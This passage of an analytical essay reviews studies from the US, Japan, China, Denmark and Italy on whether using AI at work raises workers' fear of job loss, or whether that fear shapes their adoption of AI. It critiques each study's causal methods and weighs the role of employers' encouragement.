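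The make-up of the British sample probably matters more. Non-use rose from 37 percent of those under 30 to 89 percent of those over 65, so the non-users are much older than the users, and many have presumably retired. People without a job do seem to affect the result. About 69 percent of respondents were non-users, and 49 percent of them saw a threat. Even if all users had seen a threat as rarely as the frequent users did, the share for the whole sample would be roughly 39 percent. This is as high as the share in the most worried occupational group and well above the shares in the other two, so either people outside these groups saw a threat more often, or the university calculated the figures on different bases. The Economic Innovation Group surveyed only people who had a job or were looking for one, and found a smaller gap.

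Hartley's sample has a different limitation. Dynata, which supplied it, drew respondents at random only from its own panel, and the researchers weighted the answers only by age, education, sex and race. Non-users who take online surveys may know more about AI than the average worker who doesn't use it. Anyone who had never heard of generative AI also dropped out before the question about job loss. Both could change the non-users' average, but the direction is hard to predict because people who know little about AI might answer 0 or 50.

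## Does using AI raise the fear, or does the fear hold back use?

The paralegal in the last example used AI for a year, saw what it could do, and doubled her estimate of the risk to her job. Another worker could give the same answers because he feared for his job first and took up AI to keep it. Hartley found more fear among people who used AI for more hours, which fits both cases because the study compared different people and didn't follow anyone over time.

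AI use and fear could be linked in at least four ways. Use may teach workers what AI can do, which would frighten some and reassure others. The paralegal might instead have seen it invent a court case and concluded that no law firm would leave it unsupervised. Fear may discourage use, because people avoid what upsets them. Fear may also push workers to learn AI so they don't fall behind. Or something else may cause both, as with the invoice clerk, whose employer orders him to use the software and who expects to lose his job, both because his work is easy to automate.

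More than one of these could be true in the same workforce. Suppose 100 people become more afraid, and 20 take up AI to keep pace while 20 others give it up. The share who use AI stays the same, so a study of averages would find that fear has no effect on use, even though it changed what 40 people did. This may be one reason the threats in the consulting firm's survey were so weakly related to adoption.

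| Route | A test | Result if the route is real |
|---|---|---|
| Use changes fear | Give AI tools to randomly chosen workers | Their fear rises or falls compared with everyone else's |
| Fear discourages use | Change the fear of randomly chosen workers, for example with information about automation | Those who become more afraid use AI less |
| Fear pushes workers to learn | The same test | Those who become more afraid use AI more, or sign up for training |
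| Occupation or employer drives both | Compare workers who do the same job under the same rules | The link between use and fear shrinks or disappears |

Fear is harder to randomize than use. A researcher who tells an accountant that AI can do half of her tasks gives her a reason to worry, but also a reason to try it. If she then uses it more, the researcher can't tell whether she is afraid of falling behind or has learned that it saves time. Giving another group of accountants news only about AI's usefulness would help, although it is hard to think of such news that wouldn't worry some of them.

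### The same workers over several years

Without random assignment, researchers can follow the same people and see whether their use and their fear change together. Makridis did this in a study of fear using four waves of the Gallup Workforce Panel, a group of American employees whom Gallup surveys repeatedly, between 2023 and early 2026. The companion paper, *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026), reports that Gallup has surveyed more than 30,000 employees for the panel since 2023.

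Workers in the panel estimated how likely it is that new technology, automation, robots or AI will eliminate their job within five years. In most waves 3 to 4 percent answered "very likely", and about 14 to 19 percent answered "somewhat likely" or "very likely". These answers are forecasts, not reports of worry, and they aren't specific to AI.

In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis reports that people who used AI daily or several times a week were, in most waves, more than twice as likely to expect their job to be eliminated as people who used it a few times a month or year. The gap was widest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points. Since only 3 to 4 percent of workers overall expected to lose their job this way, a gap that wide is possible only if frequent users were a small minority at the time. For example, if they made up a tenth of workers, 9.7 percent of them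 and 3 percent of the rest would give 3.7 percent overall.

Across the study's main statistical models, frequent use was associated with 3 to 12.9 points more perceived risk. The range is wide because the models hold different factors constant. Only 14 to 19 percent of all workers see the danger as at least somewhat likely, so a difference of 12.9 points would be very large, while 3 points is less than the change in that overall share between waves.

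Workers who rated their workplace more highly were less afraid. Each one-standard-deviation increase in workplace quality was associated with 13 to 24 percent lower odds of reporting a higher risk of job loss. For a worker with a 19 percent chance of calling job loss at least somewhat likely, this would lower the chance to between 15 and 17 percent. Workers who gave their organization the highest rating for caring about their wellbeing were 6 to 6.8 percentage points less likely to expect job loss.

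Nearly all of this difference was among frequent users, since people who seldom used AI reported about the same level of fear under good and bad management. According to the study's abstract, the extra fear associated with frequent use was up to 9.0 points smaller among workers who rated their wellbeing highest. Gallup's article about the study gives 11.1 points for wellbeing and 6.8 points for feeling respected. The figures presumably come from different versions of the model. In the strictest model that includes respect, frequent use was associated with 6 extra points of fear, so if the 6.8 belongs to that model, frequent users who felt fully respected were no more afraid than anyone else.

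Makridis suggests that workers start to feel expendable when AI becomes part of their daily routine and their manager doesn't tell them what this means for them. That is plausible, but a growing firm may both treat its staff well and have no reason to dismiss anyone. Its employees would be calm because business was good, whatever their managers told them.

The study partly deals with such objections by comparing workers with themselves. If a pessimist uses AI daily and fears for her job in both 2024 and 2026, while an optimist never uses it and never worries, comparing the two would suggest that AI use raises fear. Tracking each worker's answers over time would show no such link, because neither has changed. The method therefore rules out explanations based on anything that stays the same, such as temperament or a type of job that the worker keeps throughout. Makridis also adjusted for trends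 within industries and occupations, which removes the effect of events that alarm a whole profession at once. Occupation matters here, since workers whose jobs were more exposed to AI saw more danger, and the gap between them and others began to widen in early 2026.

Changes that affect one worker or one firm at a particular time can still create a link between use and fear. If an employer announces a restructuring and orders everyone to use a chatbot in the same month, employees will report more use and more fear, even if the chatbot caused none of the fear. A new manager or a bad quarter could have a similar effect.

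The method also doesn't show which came first. A worker who started using AI in spring and became worried in summer would give Gallup the same answers in autumn as one who became worried first and then started using AI. Researchers could learn more by checking whether people who were worried in one wave were more likely to have taken up AI by the next, and whether new users became more worried than people who hadn't started. Repeated surveys make this possible, but if a worker became worried and started using AI in the months between two waves, researchers still couldn't tell which happened first.

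Gallup's headline, that using AI more doesn't reassure workers but managers do, is therefore too strong. Gallup also sells advice on management and employee engagement, so it benefits from this conclusion about managers.

The same caution applies to the fear's apparent effects. In waves when workers thought they were at least somewhat likely to lose their job, their engagement was 0.20 standard deviations lower and their burnout 0.18 higher than when they had no such concern. They were also 4.1 percentage points more likely to be looking for another job. The fear may well have caused these changes, but people who are already tired of a job may also become more pessimistic about its future.

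### An attempt to isolate the effect of fear

The Japanese study *The Impact of AI-Induced Job Replacement Anxiety on Work Motivation, Turnover Intention* (Yamada, Kursim and colleagues, 2026) tried to establish the direction of cause and effect by using a variable that should influence fear without being influenced by it. In an online survey from December 2025 to February 2026, respondents rated the statement "I am anxious that my job might be replaced by AI" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Like Brougham and Haar's item, it measures worry about the respondent's own job. Of the 9,117 workers in the analysis, 47 percent strongly disagreed, and only 17 percent agreed even somewhat.

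The variable is an index by the International Labour Organization (ILO) that estimates how far generative AI could automate each occupation, from 0 to 1. A worker's personality can't change the index, so if people in highly rated occupations are more anxious, the anxiety presumably comes from the occupation. The researchers then check whether these people are also less motivated, and attribute any difference in motivation to the difference in anxiety. Economists call a variable used in this way an instrument.

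In the linear version of the analysis, workers in occupations rated 0.1 higher on the index were about 0.08 points more anxious on the seven-point scale and about 0.17 points less engaged. The engagement scale runs from 3 to 12 and sums three answers about energy, pride and fit with the job. Dividing the engagement difference by the anxiety difference gives the reported effect, a loss of 2.1 points of engagement for each point of anxiety.

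This method works only if the occupation's rating affects engagement solely through anxiety. Yamada and colleagues argue that the index measures technical potential rather than what any firm has done, and note that they controlled for education and type of employment. But clerical work ranks high on such indexes, and many people found it less absorbing than teaching or nursing long before ChatGPT. If the nature of the work explained the entire 0.17-point difference, fear would have no effect, yet the method would still yield an estimated loss of 2.1 points. The researchers could not control for occupation itself because their instrument is based almost entirely on it. They assigned each worker a rating based on the combination of industry, from 20 categories, and job type, from nine.

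The estimated effect also looks too large. At 2.1 points for each step, moving from the lowest to the highest anxiety would lower engagement by 12.7 points, on a scale that spans only nine. The estimate for finding one's work meaningful has the same problem. A linear estimate needn't hold over the full range of anxiety, but effects this large suggest that the instrument reflects more than fear. A simple test would be to check whether workers in the highly rated occupations were already less engaged before 2022. This may be possible with the survey's five earlier waves, if they included the same questions.

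Yamada and colleagues instead prefer an ordered probit model, which treats the answers as ranked categories and estimates anxiety and its consequences together. They also repeated both analyses with an automation-risk index made for Japan. Their results depend heavily on these choices.

| Outcome of more anxiety | Main method, ILO index | Main method, Japanese index | Linear method, ILO index | Linear method, Japanese index |
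|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work engagement | lower | lower | lower | lower |
| Finding work meaningful | lower | lower | lower | lower |
| Job satisfaction | no clear effect | partly lower | lower | lower |
| Wanting to quit | higher | higher | no effect | higher |
| Doing the bare minimum | no clear effect | no clear effect | higher | higher |
| Psychological distress | no clear effect | higher | no clear effect | higher |

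Only the first two findings hold throughout, and the nature of the work could explain those two most easily. The paper's summary says that anxiety makes people want to quit, but in the linear check with the ILO index the effect was 0.006 on a four-point scale, which is practically zero. The paper also argues that anxious Japanese workers don't cut back to the bare minimum because slacking would mark them out for replacement, but in both linear checks the anxious workers did cut back.

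Anxiety raised the wish to quit among workers up to 35 and over 55 but lowered it among those in between, whom Yamada and colleagues describe as locked in by Japan's system of long-term employment. It worsened mental health among the youngest group and the self-employed. It also made the self-employed more engaged and less inclined to quit, but I would not put much weight on these last two results. There were only 587 self-employed workers, and the ILO index, which served as the instrument, hardly predicted their anxiety in the equations for those outcomes, so the estimates rest on the model's assumptions about how unmeasured influences are distributed.

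The study doesn't measure adoption as an outcome, so it can't show whether fear holds back use. The survey asked its detailed questions about AI only of people who had used it, and the researchers excluded the 51 percent of respondents who never had, the people whom fear could have kept away. For the remaining workers, the analysis includes whether they used AI at work, and whether on a free or a paid plan, only as control variables.

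### Learning out of fear

In the same survey, about 26 percent agreed at least somewhat that they were anxious about failing to keep up with AI, compared with the 17 percent who were anxious about replacement. People who fear falling behind can respond by practising with AI, so this anxiety may lead some of them to use it more.

A Chinese study tested whether using AI raises fear and whether that fear then leads to learning. Qian, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *"Remaining Vigilant" While "Enjoying Prosperity"*, surveyed employees of nine high-tech companies three times, a week apart, in the winter of 2023–24. The 350 who completed all three surveys reported their use of AI in the first, their anxiety about replacement in the second and their efforts to develop new skills in the third. Use correlated with anxiety at 0.48, and anxiety with skill development at 0.53. In their model, anxiety accounted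 for about a third of the connection between use and skill development (an indirect link of 0.130, compared with a direct link of 0.264).

The order of the questions doesn't establish the order of events. A person who was anxious in the second week was probably anxious in the first, and may have started using AI for that reason. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have established cause and effect. All the correlations they highlight, including those with absorption in one's work and with innovative behaviour, lie between about 0.4 and 0.55, as one would expect if some employees tended to agree with most statements.

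The survey's wording also isn't specific to generative AI. The example given from the anxiety scale is about humanoid robots causing job losses, and the survey defined AI to include intelligent robots and big data. The skills measure covers any skills the employee may need in future, so a worker who responds to AI by training as an electrician would score high. The study gives some support to the idea that fear can motivate people, but not that it makes them use generative AI.

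### Giving people AI to use

A trial can show whether using AI raises the fear, because the researchers decide who uses it. Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) report an early one in *Dear Diary*, run at a large software company in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned engineers who had not used GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, to use it for three weeks or go without. Before and after, the engineers rated statements about themselves, including "I cannot be replaced by AI". At the start, 65 percent of all participants agreed and 10 percent thought AI could replace them.

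After three weeks, the engineers who used Copilot liked AI coding tools more (from 2.72 to 3.61 on average) and found them more useful (from 2.93 to 3.51). Their answers about whether the tool could replace them did not change significantly.

Agreement with another statement, "I possess a unique set of technical skills", rose from 4.22 to 4.46 among engineers with Copilot. It also rose from 4.23 to 4.46 in the control group, which did not have Copilot, so something other than the tool must have been responsible, perhaps the constant news about AI that summer. Without that comparison, the researchers might have concluded that working with AI makes people feel more special.

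The trial was small and lost many participants. Its final analysis covers 35 engineers with Copilot and 29 without. A before-and-after comparison of 35 people will usually miss a change smaller than about half a standard deviation. The researchers also excluded people who didn't follow their instructions, including the quarter or so of engineers who were supposed to use Copilot but never did. If some of these engineers avoided it out of fear, the trial removed the people whose behaviour would show that fear holds back use.

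An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. In the written comments, some engineers felt less threatened after using Copilot, while others expected that firms would soon need fewer developers. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but a finding of no change does little to promote Copilot. The study's age is a greater limitation. One participant complained that Copilot mostly completed single lines of code, and engineers who see AI write whole programs may answer differently.

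Theophilou, Koyutürk and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits*, asked school pupils to rate both kinds of threat before and after using ChatGPT. They held a two-hour workshop in Palermo with 21 pupils aged 16 to 18. The pupils asked ChatGPT to act as a teacher and explain democracy, heard about its limits and how to write better instructions, and then tried again. Twenty pupils gave usable ratings on five statements for each kind of threat, which closely resemble the statements used in the android experiments.

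| Statement or average (1 to 7) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic threat, average | 4.17 | 3.73 |
| Identity threat, average | 4.08 | 3.57 |
| AI is causing job losses | 4.60 | 3.30 |
| AI will not replace workers | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| The boundary between human and machine is becoming less clear | 4.60 | 3.73 |

Both averages fell by roughly a third of a standard deviation. The pupils became much less likely to say that AI is causing job losses, but no more likely to say that it won't replace workers. They may have come to see the danger as more distant, or the pattern may be noise in the answers of 20 teenagers.

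The study had no control group, so the fall could have the same cause as the rise in confidence among the engineers without Copilot. Filling in the same questionnaire twice in two hours can change answers by itself, and the pupils knew the purpose of the workshop. Theophilou and colleagues also designed the first task to show how poorly ChatGPT followed complex instructions, and the instructor then explained its weaknesses. A workshop that showed ChatGPT at its best might have raised both ratings. The study suggests that teaching people about AI's failings can calm them for an afternoon, but it does not show that experience with AI at work does the same.

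### What non-users say, and what employers decide

A more direct way to find out whether fear holds back use is to ask people why they don't use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) did this in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, a survey of about 18,000 Danish workers between November 2023 and January 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations in which ChatGPT can save time, including accounting, teaching and software development. The study looked at tasks that workers said ChatGPT could do in half the time but that they still didn't intend to use it for.

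The most common reason was that they needed training (42 percent), followed by employers' restrictions (36 percent). Fewer than 9 percent mentioned fear of becoming redundant or dependent on technology. This answer combines two different fears, as the AI Anxiety Scale does, so the share who avoided AI because they feared for their jobs may have been even lower.

These answers probably understate the role of fear, because "I need training" is easier to admit than "I am afraid". The need for training was 28 percent less common among those who had tried ChatGPT, and Humlum and Vestergaard think some of the reported need may be reluctance to try. The question also leaves out people who deal with their fear by deciding AI is useless, since they wouldn't have said it could halve their time. But fear would be the main reason only if it were hidden behind a great many of the other answers.

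Fear mattered more in some occupations. Customer service representatives avoided ChatGPT because they feared being replaced or becoming dependent on it. Journalists and teachers, for whom writing is central, resisted it because it made their work less enjoyable.

In an experiment within the Danish survey, a random group of participants learned how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save in their tasks. This changed their beliefs for at least two weeks, but they used ChatGPT no more than the others did. Humlum and Vestergaard attribute this to the practical barriers that workers had named. The information was about usefulness, but a customer service agent who reads that software can halve the time for most of her tasks may also see it as a warning. Some people may therefore have become keener to use ChatGPT and others more afraid, with no change in average use.

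Employers' decisions are much more strongly linked to AI use than fear is in any of these studies. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024 and compared people in the same occupation with similar age, gender and experience. Where the employer did nothing to promote AI chatbots, 41 percent had used one at work. The share was 57 percent where the employer only provided a chatbot, 69 percent where it only offered training, and 76 percent where it only encouraged use. Where the employer did all three, 93 percent had used one and 28 percent used one daily, compared with 7 percent daily use where it did nothing.

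In the Danish figures, a worker's chance of having used AI differed by 52 points between the employers that encouraged it least and most. In the consulting firm, a noticeably greater threat to status went with a drop of about 3 points. The Danish figures don't prove that encouragement caused the whole difference, because employers may encourage AI where staff are already enthusiastic. But workplaces' measurable characteristics, such as age, productivity and ownership, explained only 1.3 percent of the variation in encouragement within occupations. Much of that variation seems to depend on what individual managers happened to decide.

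The employer may well be driving both use and fear. A worker whose manager tells everyone to use AI will use it, and may also wonder why the manager is so keen. In that case, users would be more afraid because of the instruction, not because of what they learned from using the software. Actual losses of earnings or hours are a less likely explanation, at least in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the survey to official records and found that, two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbot users' earnings and hours had developed like those of comparable non-users. They could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent.

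Because similar employers made such different decisions, researchers could compare the fears of workers whose employers encourage AI with those of workers whose employers don't. But this has the same weakness as the Japanese instrument. Encouragement may frighten people directly, so a difference in fear wouldn't show that use caused it. A firm could avoid much of this problem by announcing the same policy to all its offices and introducing the software in half of them, chosen at random, six months before the rest. Just before the second half got access, the firm could ask everyone whether they worried about losing their job to AI and whether they worried that AI was taking away what makes people special.
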